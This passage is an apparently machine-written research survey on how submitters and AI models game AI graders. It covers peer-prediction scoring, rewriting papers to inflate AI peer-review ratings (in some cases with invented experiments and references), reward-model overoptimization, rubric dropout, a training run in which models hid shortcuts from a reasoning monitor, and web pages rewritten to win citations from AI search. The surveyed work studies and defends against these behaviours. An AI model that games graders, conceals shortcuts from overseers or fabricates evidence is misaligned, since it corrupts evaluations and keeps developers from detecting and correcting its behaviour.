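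The critic scores a text by the information it shares with other texts, which false additions may leave intact. On news articles, it gave 0.62 to summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy, which kept most of the shared facts, and 0.64 to summaries written by people. Summaries with altered facts scored only 0.37. The ordinary grader did much worse without the article, giving 0.78 to the conspiracy summaries and 0.12 to the human ones.

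Low-effort versions of peer reviews scored 0.89 and faithful ones 0.90. A careless review that names the paper's method is still recognizably about that paper, so checking whether two reviews share a source hardly tests their quality.

Splitting the reference into statements helps, but the critic then checks only whether the submission contains the reference's points, not whether the submission's other claims are true. A reviewer who makes thirty specific guesses about a paper, three of which match the reference, scores as well as one who reports only those three points. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the guesses draw on the paper. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they didn't test submitters who add as much source-specific detail as possible, and recommend further quality controls.

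A correct point that the reference misses earns nothing, as in Lu and colleagues' rule for homework reviews. This matters most for original work. Two good research papers on the same question may not overlap the way two good reviews of the same paper should, and a new idea is the part least likely to appear in an independent text. The method therefore suits reviews, summaries and factual answers better than papers or creative bids.

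### When the reference isn't independent

In the example with two reviewers, suppose the reference comes from an AI model that reaches the right verdict 80% of the time and is equally accurate on flawed and sound papers. An independent expert who is right 95% of the time agrees with it on 77% of papers and shares 0.27 with it. A submitter who uses the same model and gets the same verdicts shares 0.50, the highest possible value, and would still share 0.50 if the model were right only 60% of the time. Scoring against a reference from a similar model therefore rewards a submitter for making the same mistakes.

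Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found a related problem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* when they scored each model's answer by how much it helped a separate model predict the other answers. Four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions, some instructed to deceive. With one deceiver, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones. With two or three, deceptive answers scored higher when the predictor was a 7-billion-parameter model. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three.

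The correlation between the scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Popular errors that many models share might explain the negative correlation.

The guarantee doesn't hold for a submitter who can see or predict the reference, because the proof assumes that changes to the text don't depend on the reference. If a conference generates its references with a public model and a known prompt, a reviewer can run the same model and copy its points. Repeated scoring also leaks the reference, because a submitter who adds one claim at a time and watches the score can work out which claims the reference contains. The designer should therefore keep references secret and release scores only after the last submission.

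Submitters may also coordinate on something easier to observe than the truth. If peer graders can all see an essay's length, they can base their grades on it and still predict one another's grades. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that when people have several such signals, no peer-prediction rule that works without knowledge of the setting can always make honest effort the outcome everyone prefers. It recommends ignoring peers' reports and checking some reports against the truth, which takes fewer checks than combining the two methods.

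*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones, and they were less honest than workers with no incentive to tell the truth. The game used an early payment rule. Rewarding mutual information instead would remove the gain from everyone giving the same answer.

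Limiting what people can report can give them another reason to lie. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that rules that reward truthful reports when people have only a yes-or-no impression generally fail to do so when impressions vary in strength. A reviewer who finds a paper borderline may then earn more by giving the verdict that peers are more likely to give. Written reviews let people express such doubts, which should reduce the problem.

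### Training against the score

These comparisons used manipulations fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues note that models optimized against a metric may discover others, and they call for tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score. Their zero failures show resistance only to the six known manipulations they tested.

Training experiments provide some evidence about stronger optimization pressure. Qiu, Carroll and Allen first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, computed by a 0.135-billion-parameter model. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter grader. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used the information shared between different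 models' answers to control how much each model learned from the group. The models became more accurate on several mathematics benchmarks without being given correct answers to train on.

Both results come largely from questions with definite answers, on which independent models will agree when they are correct. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen's training experiment, most of the answers also came from models that were not instructed to deceive. A harder test would be to train every model on the same score in a subject where they make the same errors.

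## Experiments that rewrite submissions for a fixed AI grader

Xu and colleagues' 30 manipulation tests used edits chosen in advance. Four studies from 2026 measure how much submitters can gain by rewriting their work for a fixed AI grader, in most cases by trying many versions and keeping the best. Three rewrite research papers, and the fourth mainly rewrites chatbot answers.

### Changing only the abstract

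*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* describes the most tightly controlled of these experiments. The researchers changed only the abstracts of 100 papers. An abstract makes up about 3.5% of a conference paper. Forty of the papers were written by humans and rejected by ICLR in 2025. Another 40 were written by AI and rejected by Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems, and 20 came from the journal *Nature Communications*.

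In most runs, a language model wrote four new versions of the abstract, and the AI grader reviewed the paper six times with each. The version with the highest average rating became the starting point for the next round if its rating beat the current version's. After five rounds, the program had tried 20 abstracts, which took about five minutes and cost about one dollar per paper.

The researchers tried three kinds of rewriting: one kept the exact meaning, one produced a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's contribution. They compared eight reviews of the final version with eight of the original, and counted the rewrite as a success if the average rating rose significantly (p < 0.05).

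About 38% of the 80 conference papers succeeded when the best of each paper's three new abstracts was counted. Among the successes, the rating rose by 1.31 points on a 10-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader and by 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini. Writing a new abstract from a summary worked best.

Luck can't explain the 38% success rate. Each of the three tests has a 5% chance of a false success, so at most 15% of papers would have succeeded if rewriting had no effect. The study also reports that scores rose at all for more than 60% of papers, but this is much weaker evidence. Even if all three new abstracts were no better than the original, at least one would score higher by luck in up to 75% of cases.

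The journal papers gained less. The summary method succeeded on 4 of the 20 with Gemini as the grader and on 1 with GPT, which is what luck alone would produce. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is about 1.5% of the text.

Smoother writing doesn't seem to explain the gains. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation, although a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. The new abstracts also scored no better on a standard measure of fluency. With two of the three methods, repeated reviews agreed more closely after the rewrite, so an editor who ran the grader several times as a check would have more confidence in the inflated rating.

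### Changing the presentation of a whole paper

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had a program edit more than 500 recent unpublished preprints. The program could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the descriptions of methods and results, but it could not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

The program read three AI reviews of a paper and chose from more than 20 strategies to answer the criticisms. It kept a new version only if the next reviews praised the paper more without criticizing it much more harshly. After up to eight rounds, ratings rose by 1.21 points on average across three graders, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Choosing the best of eight rounds lets luck inflate the average gain, but only by about 0.2 points, because repeated reviews of the same paper varied little.

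On a subset of the papers, Yang, Sha and colleagues compared their program with simpler methods.

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Abstract only, eight rounds | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Whole paper, eight rounds, fixed strategies | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Whole paper, up to eight rounds, strategies chosen from the reviews | 1.53 | 1.02 |

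The method in the first row comes from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which reports a similar gain. The researchers gave a language model the full text of a paper and one AI review, and asked it for a version that would score higher. They tested 60 ICLR papers with four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three graders. Ratings rose by an average of 0.45 points across the 24 combinations, but some papers' ratings fell. A submitter who rewrites only once can't discard a version that the grader rates lower.

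Edits that changed how the grader interpreted a paper worked better than edits that polished the prose. Yang, Sha and colleagues' program kept 49% of the versions that repositioned the paper relative to earlier work and 45% of those that expanded the discussion, but only 28% of those that polished the prose.

In one example, a paper's score rose from 3 to 6 after a rewrite, although the paper still tested its method on the same two datasets. The first review called two datasets too few for a top conference. The rewritten paper described the datasets as complementary, and the new review repeated this as a strength. The new review still mentioned the small number of datasets, but in milder terms.

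Rewrites increased praise more often than they reduced criticism. Reviews became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86% of rounds, but their criticism became harsher in 32%. In about one in six of the rounds where the rating rose, the criticism also became harsher.

### Choosing style changes by trial and error

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) treated the choice of edits as a bandit problem. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines that have paid well and machines not yet tried.

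In each of 25 rounds, the program took one of its three best answers so far. It predicted how much each kind of edit would raise the score, added a bonus for kinds it had rarely tried, and picked the kind with the highest total. A small language model made the edit, the grader scored the result, and the program updated its predictions. The edits included lengthening the answer, adding formatting and making the tone more cheerful.

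On two sets of chatbot questions, this raised scores by 1.3 to 2.0 points on average, depending on which of five graders scored the answers. Hidden instructions to the grader raised them by 0.7 to 1.3 points, though with only one attempt each. An older trick raised them by 0.4 to 1.1 points. It dates from 2024, when researchers found that empty answers unrelated to the question could win on automatic chatbot benchmarks.

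The next table shows the results of an experiment on AI peer review.

| Grader | Original | Repeated general rewriting | Random style edits | Learned style edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 6.84 | 7.31 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 6.59 | 7.18 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.17 | 8.34 | 8.38 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.53 | 7.53 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.01 | 6.37 | 6.43 | 6.50 |

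The gain from learned edits ranged from 0.24 points with o3-mini to 2.16 with Gemini. Random edits produced more than 80% of that gain with four of the five graders, so most of it came from trying many edits and keeping the best. Some of the gain is luck, because each figure after the first column is the best of up to 25 scores. The appendix describes the edited text as a review of each paper, not the paper itself, so this experiment is weaker evidence about rewriting papers than the other three studies.

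### Whether the work stayed the same

A higher score shows gaming only if the new version is no better than the old one. The abstract-only experiment controls for this mainly by leaving the rest of the paper unchanged. For the method that kept the exact meaning, a language model also checked each new abstract against the original. The researchers assume that experts would rate both versions about equally.

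Yang, Sha and colleagues asked three people to compare 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original. Based on their average ratings, 20 of the 30 pairs had the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 to 2, agreement between the versions averaged 1.93 for the experimental set-up but only 0.97 for the main claims. The rewriting had therefore changed what many papers claimed. A rewrite that claims more on the same evidence is still gaming. But some additions, such as an explanation of why a comparison was impractical, might also improve an expert's opinion of the paper.

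The single rewrites in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* sometimes changed the evidence. The researchers inspected five papers that had gained at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an invented experiment with made-up results, and another had a new theorem that the original never proved. Fabrication may therefore account for some of the average gain. The inspection covered only five papers, all chosen for their large gains, so it can't show how often this happens.

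Yang, Hooi and colleagues used language models to check whether edits preserved meaning. GPT-5 rated edits to length and format as almost perfectly similar to the originals, but edits that added an invented reference scored only 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1. Inventing a reference, or claiming that other evaluators liked the answer, is deception rather than a change of style.

The cleanest evidence is that some ratings rose even when the abstract's meaning stayed exactly the same, although this method succeeded less often than writing a new abstract from a summary.

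### Submitting to a different grader

A submitter may not know which model will grade the work. In the abstract-only experiment, researchers took abstracts written for one grader and tested them on larger models from the same company, on models from another company, and with different review instructions. Fewer papers succeeded, but the average rise among the successes stayed about the same. That average is less informative than it looks, because small rises rarely count as successes and so are mostly left out of it.

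Yang, Sha and colleagues reported the average gain for all papers in a subset, which avoids this problem.

| Paper rewritten for | Graded by Sonnet 4 | Graded by Sonnet 4.5 | Graded by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Papers gained an average of 1.42 points with the grader the submitter had practised on and 0.88 points with a different grader, so about 60% of the gain carried over. They also gained when Sonnet 4.5 graded them under two other conferences' guidelines.

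The style edits of Yang, Hooi and colleagues transferred less well between graders. Longer answers and italics raised scores with all five graders, but special characters raised scores with Gemini and Qwen and lowered them with o3-mini and DeepSeek. This is probably because formatting tricks exploit the quirks of one model, while a more impressive account of a paper's importance raises scores with most models. If so, keeping the choice of grader secret would protect better against formatting tricks than against more impressive claims of importance.

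### Whether the gains change the ranking

For a designer who wants to pick the best submissions, the average gain matters less than how much gains differ between submitters. The four studies contain only some indirect evidence on this, because none reports how well the grader's ranking matched an expert ranking before and after rewriting.

The 38% success rate for GPT 5.4 Mini could occur even if every paper gained the same amount. Suppose every paper gained exactly 0.5 points, and repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Comparing eight reviews with eight others would then detect the gain in about 38% of papers. The measured gain in those papers would average about 0.88 points, because the test picks out papers whose new scores happened to be high. The study reports these same figures.

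More than half of the papers first rated below 4 succeeded, and their ratings rose by at least 1.25 points on average. Fewer than 30% of papers first rated from 4 up to 7 succeeded, and their ratings rose by about 0.75 points on average. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gain was at least 0.6 points across the lower group and at most about 0.2 across the higher one. Rewriting would then narrow the gap between the groups by about 0.4 points. Some of this narrowing may be due to luck in the first ratings, but averaging eight reviews limits that effect.

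A narrower gap can leave the order unchanged, but the ranking is at greater risk when papers of similar quality gain different amounts. In the abstract-only experiment, human-written papers succeeded much more often than AI-written ones with similar starting ratings, except when the rewriting exaggerated the contribution. AI-written papers may already use the style that the grader rewards, which would put human authors who don't rewrite at a disadvantage.

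Yang, Hooi and colleagues' results also show uneven gains. On AlpacaEval, one of the chatbot question sets, the average score rose from 6.35 to 8.55 and the standard deviation fell from 2.72 to 1.31. Equal gains would have left the standard deviation unchanged, so answers with low scores must have gained more, and the gains must have had a standard deviation of at least 2.72 − 1.31 = 1.41 points. The scale ends at 9, which explains part of this. One model wrote all the original answers, so the result shows that gains vary between questions but not whether they vary between competing submitters.

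A paper's quality still limits how much rewriting can raise its rating. Yang, Sha and colleagues found that ratings stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with clear experimental gaps, such as testing on a single dataset. If everyone rewrites, a paper with strong experiments may keep some of its lead.

The four studies apply the same treatment to every submission, but in practice only some authors will rewrite for the grader. The next table compares the gain from rewriting with the difference between accepted and rejected papers. Yang, Sha and colleagues measured that difference on 64 other papers, which human reviewers had accepted or rejected.

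| Grader | Accepted papers' lead over rejected ones | Average gain from rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.17 | 0.91 |

With either Claude model, an average rejected paper would overtake an average accepted one if only the rejected paper's author rewrote it. Sonnet 4's ratings of those papers had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings and a standard deviation of about one point. By the formula from the previous section, the correlation would fall to about 0.48 if half of the authors rewrote their papers and the choice to rewrite was unrelated to quality. It would stay at 0.59 if every paper's rating rose by the same amount.

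Authors who rewrite may also differ in how much they spend. In the abstract-only experiment, the researchers chose one paper that hadn't gained significantly and spent about 17 times the usual budget on it. Its rating had risen by about 0.5 points with the usual budget, and it rose by about one more point with the larger one. One paper selected this way doesn't show the typical return, but the result suggests that the ability to game the grader depends partly on money.

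### Clearer instructions and more graders

Detailed instructions haven't prevented these gains. Yang, Sha and colleagues gave their graders ICLR's full reviewer guidelines, with definitions for every rating. In the abstract-only experiment, abstracts written for a grader with moderately detailed instructions also raised ratings when the instructions were more elaborate. Neither study let the submitter adapt separately to rubrics of different clarity, so a clearer rubric might still reduce the gain.

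Asking for separate ratings doesn't isolate the science from the writing either, since a new abstract raised the ratings for soundness and contribution more than the one for presentation. Yang, Sha and colleagues propose, but didn't test, having the grader judge the methods, experiments and results before the writing and independently of it. A designer could go further and withhold the abstract and discussion during the first step, although the grader would then have less context for judging why the results matter.

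Using several graders helps somewhat. Based on the transfer table, averaging the ratings of all three graders would have reduced the gain from 1.42 to 1.06 points, about a quarter, if the submitter optimized against only one of them. A submitter who optimizes against the whole panel would probably gain more.

Yang, Hooi and colleagues tested a cheaper way to vary the grader, writing three versions of the grading instructions and picking one at random each time. The average gain fell 43%, from 3.11 to 1.77 points. Randomizing the instructions makes each score less reliable as feedback, so the program learns less from its 25 attempts. A submitter could probably recover part of the loss by scoring each version several times.

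### Removing or detecting style

A designer can also try to subtract the effect of style from the score. Yang, Hooi and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted scores from simple features such as length and headings, then removed the predicted part. The optimized AlpacaEval answers scored 8.55 before this adjustment and 8.57 after it. Adjusting with a more flexible regression on 18 features gave 8.48.

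Having a language model rewrite every answer in a plain style worked much better on average. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. Arena-Hard is the second set of chatbot questions.

| Questions and treatment | Original answers | Answers optimized for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, no defence | 6.35 (2.72) | 8.55 (1.31) |
| AlpacaEval, style removed | 6.29 (2.63) | 6.67 (0.92) |
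| Arena-Hard, no defence | 6.09 (2.55) | 8.50 (1.09) |
| Arena-Hard, style removed | 5.45 (2.84) | 5.51 (1.14) |

The defence cut the advantage of the optimized answers from 2.20 to 0.38 points on AlpacaEval and from 2.41 to 0.06 on Arena-Hard. But it didn't restore the original scores of individual answers, which had a standard deviation of more than 2.5. The optimized answers' average score was now close to the original, but their scores were still less spread out, so some weak answers must still score too high and some strong ones too low. When the grader instead compared each answer with a reference answer, both the averages and the spreads ended up close to those of the original answers.

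Removing style also lowered the scores of honest answers on Arena-Hard by 0.64 points. Yang, Hooi and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for paper reviewing, where an automatic rewrite could distort the content.

Neither detection method worked on style edits. A filter for hidden instructions caught all of them but none of the style edits. A second language model checked the grader's explanations for signs that style had influenced the verdict. It flagged 79.5% of the optimized AlpacaEval answers and 80.8% of the original ones. On Arena-Hard, it flagged 2.8% of the optimized answers and 6.4% of the originals.

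### Graders that gather their own evidence

Another approach is to let the grader check a submission's claims instead of relying on the text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews agent graders, which work this way. An agent grader chooses a check, such as running code, opening a file or searching for a source, then records the result and uses it to decide what to check next or what verdict to give. Some systems instead follow a fixed list of checks. Running the same grader several times and taking a vote doesn't count as checking, because it adds no new evidence.

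Several graders can also divide the work. One system in the survey has each grader verify a different aspect of the answer and then combines their approvals. Another translates an informal mathematical argument into precise statements, which other programs check step by step.

Such a grader could catch the invented experiment in the rewritten ICLR paper by running the code, if the authors supplied it, and finding that it didn't produce the reported numbers. It would have more difficulty with the paper that called its two datasets complementary. It could open the files and confirm that there were two, but whether two are enough is a matter of judgment, which the paper's wording could still influence. Searching earlier work could expose an exaggerated claim of novelty, though each check takes time and money.

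You et al. compared five agent graders on three benchmarks and found uneven improvements over ordinary graders. Those benchmarks mostly measure agreement with human preferences, so they don't show whether gathering evidence makes a grader harder to game.

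## Experiments in which submitters adapt to the grader over time

The rewriting experiments kept the grader and the rule fixed, and most ran for 25 rounds or fewer. They can't show whether the work itself gets worse if a submitter keeps optimizing, how submitters respond when the designer changes the rule, or what happens when other submitters see a trick that worked. Longer experiments address these questions, mostly with AI models as the submitters.

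### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as optimization against a learned grader continues. Paying people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a grader with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This grader compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller graders on most of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against the smaller graders and tracked the gold score.

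They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the small grader picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both move the answers away from what the original model would have written, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score follows

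R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the small grader's errors offset that gain. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The next table applies the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and two values of β chosen for illustration. The gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

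| Answers to choose from | Gain with the better grader (β = 0.2) | Gain with the worse grader (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger graders and more training comparisons reduced the damage from optimization, although graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, optimization improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

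If the small graders' errors had been normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the gold score would have kept rising, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, instead of falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution, or that optimization found answers on which the graders were systematically wrong.

The same curve appears without a separate grader. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences. They used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the fall in quality.

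### How much optimization a grader can support

More training data for the grader delays the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true quality can be at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The best of n normally distributed draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the best possible use of them is to pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain over the average by only 37%.

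Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold grader of 70 billion parameters, smaller graders of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The peak gain rose in line with the square root of log M, which explained 97% to 99% of its variation. The fit was only slightly worse when about a third of the comparisons were wrong. Together with a lower limit that they also prove, the formula implies that to keep gaining from ten times as many candidate answers, a designer needs between ten and a hundred times as many comparisons.

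### Training against AI judges and rubrics

The graders in these experiments were models trained on comparisons. Many developers now have a general language model check each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and use the share of criteria met as the reward. The same rise and fall appears with this method. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, they tested each model on new questions from other benchmarks. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, graded the answers.

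With an 8-billion-parameter model on the medical questions, both graders' scores rose at first. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On the science questions, Claude's scores peaked near step 200 and had fallen by more than 21 points by step 600. Claude is also an imperfect measure of quality, but a constant bias in either grader couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

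Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across questions. An answer template that satisfies such a criterion earns a reward every time it appears. To counter this, they drop a random part of the rubric at each training step and use the same remaining criteria for all answers to a question. The table shows Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

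| Model size and subject | Peak without dropout | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

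Dropout made the fall smaller but didn't prevent it, and on the science questions the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at about the same step with or without dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a better grader would gain more by stopping at the peak than by using dropout.

The improvement is still surprising, because random weights should have about the same effect on a model in training as publishing their average. Yang, Guo and colleagues confirm that dropout leaves the expected direction of each update unchanged, apart from a scaling factor. But dropout also adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Because training takes a limited number of noisy steps, the added noise may slow the learning of narrow tricks, though they offer this explanation only as an intuition.

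Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them as a block raises that chance to 50%, and doing so improved Claude's scores further at the same dropout rate.

A better grader can reveal the training grader's mistakes, but not gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a criterion counts as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is. This panel uses the same rubric as the training grader, so neither rewards qualities the rubric omits. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore repairs faults in the rubric before training.

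A fall in true quality can be easy to miss in short runs. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model improve its work over three rounds with feedback from an AI judge. The model met every requirement on 95% of instruction-following tasks, up from 72% with a single attempt. Three rounds may have been too few for quality to start falling. On two of the four benchmarks, the AI judge also supplied the final scores, so those results couldn't have shown a fall in true quality.

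### A penalty that hid the evidence

Grading can also change what submitters reveal about their methods. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to check whether a model took a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

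During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, open mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

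The next table illustrates this with 1,000 hypothetical solutions, assuming that 100 of them contained a shortcut at the start, that the number then rose by 26%, and that the model mentioned shortcuts only when it took them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a shortcut | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcut not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
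| Chance of a shortcut when the reasoning mentions none | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The 26 extra shortcuts lower the quality of the solutions. The hidden shortcuts also deprive the developer of information, and would have done so even if the total had stayed at 100. A developer can discard a solution with an open shortcut and fix the test that allowed it, but can't tell which of the other 920 solutions contain the 46 hidden ones. A developer who counted only open shortcuts would conclude that the problem was shrinking.

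Frankel and Kartik advise putting less weight on a signal that submitters can manipulate. A model's reasoning is an extreme case, because it is most useful when it has no effect on the reward. Google cites the run as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. Developers have to commit to this policy, because they will always be tempted to punish a model when it admits to taking a shortcut.

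One small run is limited evidence, but it fits earlier work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues added a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimization, the models kept taking shortcuts and wrote reasoning that concealed them. Such concealment could remove much of the evidence that reasoning still provides. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit research institute MIRI, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the reasoning.

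### Rewriting web pages under different rules

Changing the rule can change what submitters write, and only an experiment with several rounds can show this. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated a search service in which a language model answers questions and cites web pages. The owner of some of the pages used an AI program to rewrite them over five rounds to get more citations. Before each round, the program saw the service's latest defence. After each rewrite, the service saw the old and new versions of the pages and updated its defence.

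One instruction-based defence labelled suspicious pages, moved them down the list and warned the answering model about manipulation. It had lost its effect by the second round on all three sets of questions. Over the rounds, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims and invented details.

The alternative, verifiable-content rewards (VCR), also gives pages credit for checkable facts. Each page gets a suspicion score of

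(match with known manipulation patterns × size of the edit) − credit.

The credit grows, up to a cap, with the number of facts that the rewrite makes more prominent and the original page supports. Highlighting the earphones' eight-hour battery life earns credit, but calling them "expert-recommended" without support doesn't. Pages with lower suspicion scores appear earlier in the answering model's input.

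The next table shows results for shopping questions answered by a Gemini model. The first two columns compare the visibility of the rewritten and original pages without any defence. Language models rated quality from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Visibility, defence switched off | Visibility, defence on | Quality of pages | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and warnings | +1% | −2% | 0.724 | 0.506 |
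| Removing suspicious pages | −1% | −51% | 0.741 | 0.515 |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | −1% | 0% | 0.726 | 0.515 |
| Verifiable-content rewards | +19% | +2% | 0.760 | 0.520 |

Xu, Guo and Xiong's main measure takes the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removes and adds the owner's final gain or loss compared with the original pages. VCR scored 16.6 points on this measure, and the instructions scored 0.7. VCR also scored highest in all nine combinations of question set and answering model, beating the next-best defence by an average of 12.1 points.

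This measure exaggerates the advantage. It equals the gain from rewriting with the defence off, multiplied by the share of visibility that remains with the defence on. It can be positive only if the rewritten pages would attract more citations without any defence, so a rule that made rewriting pointless would score zero.

The quality ratings are better evidence, and they favour VCR by a small margin. Among the ratings of the pages, its largest lead over the instructions was for insight, at 0.660 against 0.605. For factual accuracy it scored 0.820 against 0.778. However, in eight of the nine combinations, the rewritten pages were slightly less visible than the originals had been without a defence. VCR therefore seems to improve the rewriting that owners do, but in these simulations it gave them little reason to rewrite their pages in the first place.

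A language model counts the supported facts, so the owner might have learned to fool that model. To check for this, Xu, Guo and Xiong had three models from different companies score the final rewrites.

| Rewrites produced under | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and warnings | 0.213 | 0.180 | 0.244 |
| Verifiable-content rewards | 0.243 | 0.194 | 0.273 |

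GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Claude all gave more credit to the VCR rewrites. The advantage was about as large with Gemini as with GPT-4o-mini, which had counted the facts during the experiment, but only half as large with Claude. The check doesn't establish that the claims are true, since a false statement on the original page still earns credit.

In other tests, the main measure turned negative without the penalty for manipulation. Giving the answering model the same information about supported facts as text, without reordering the pages, worked no better than having no reward. When the owner's program knew the exact rule, VCR's advantage shrank but didn't disappear. When the owner could supply a separate page as evidence for its claims, many invented claims went undetected. This is Della Penna's problem of submitters who influence the verdict that determines their reward, and checking against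 the earlier version of the page avoids it.

### Copying a solution that the grader accepted

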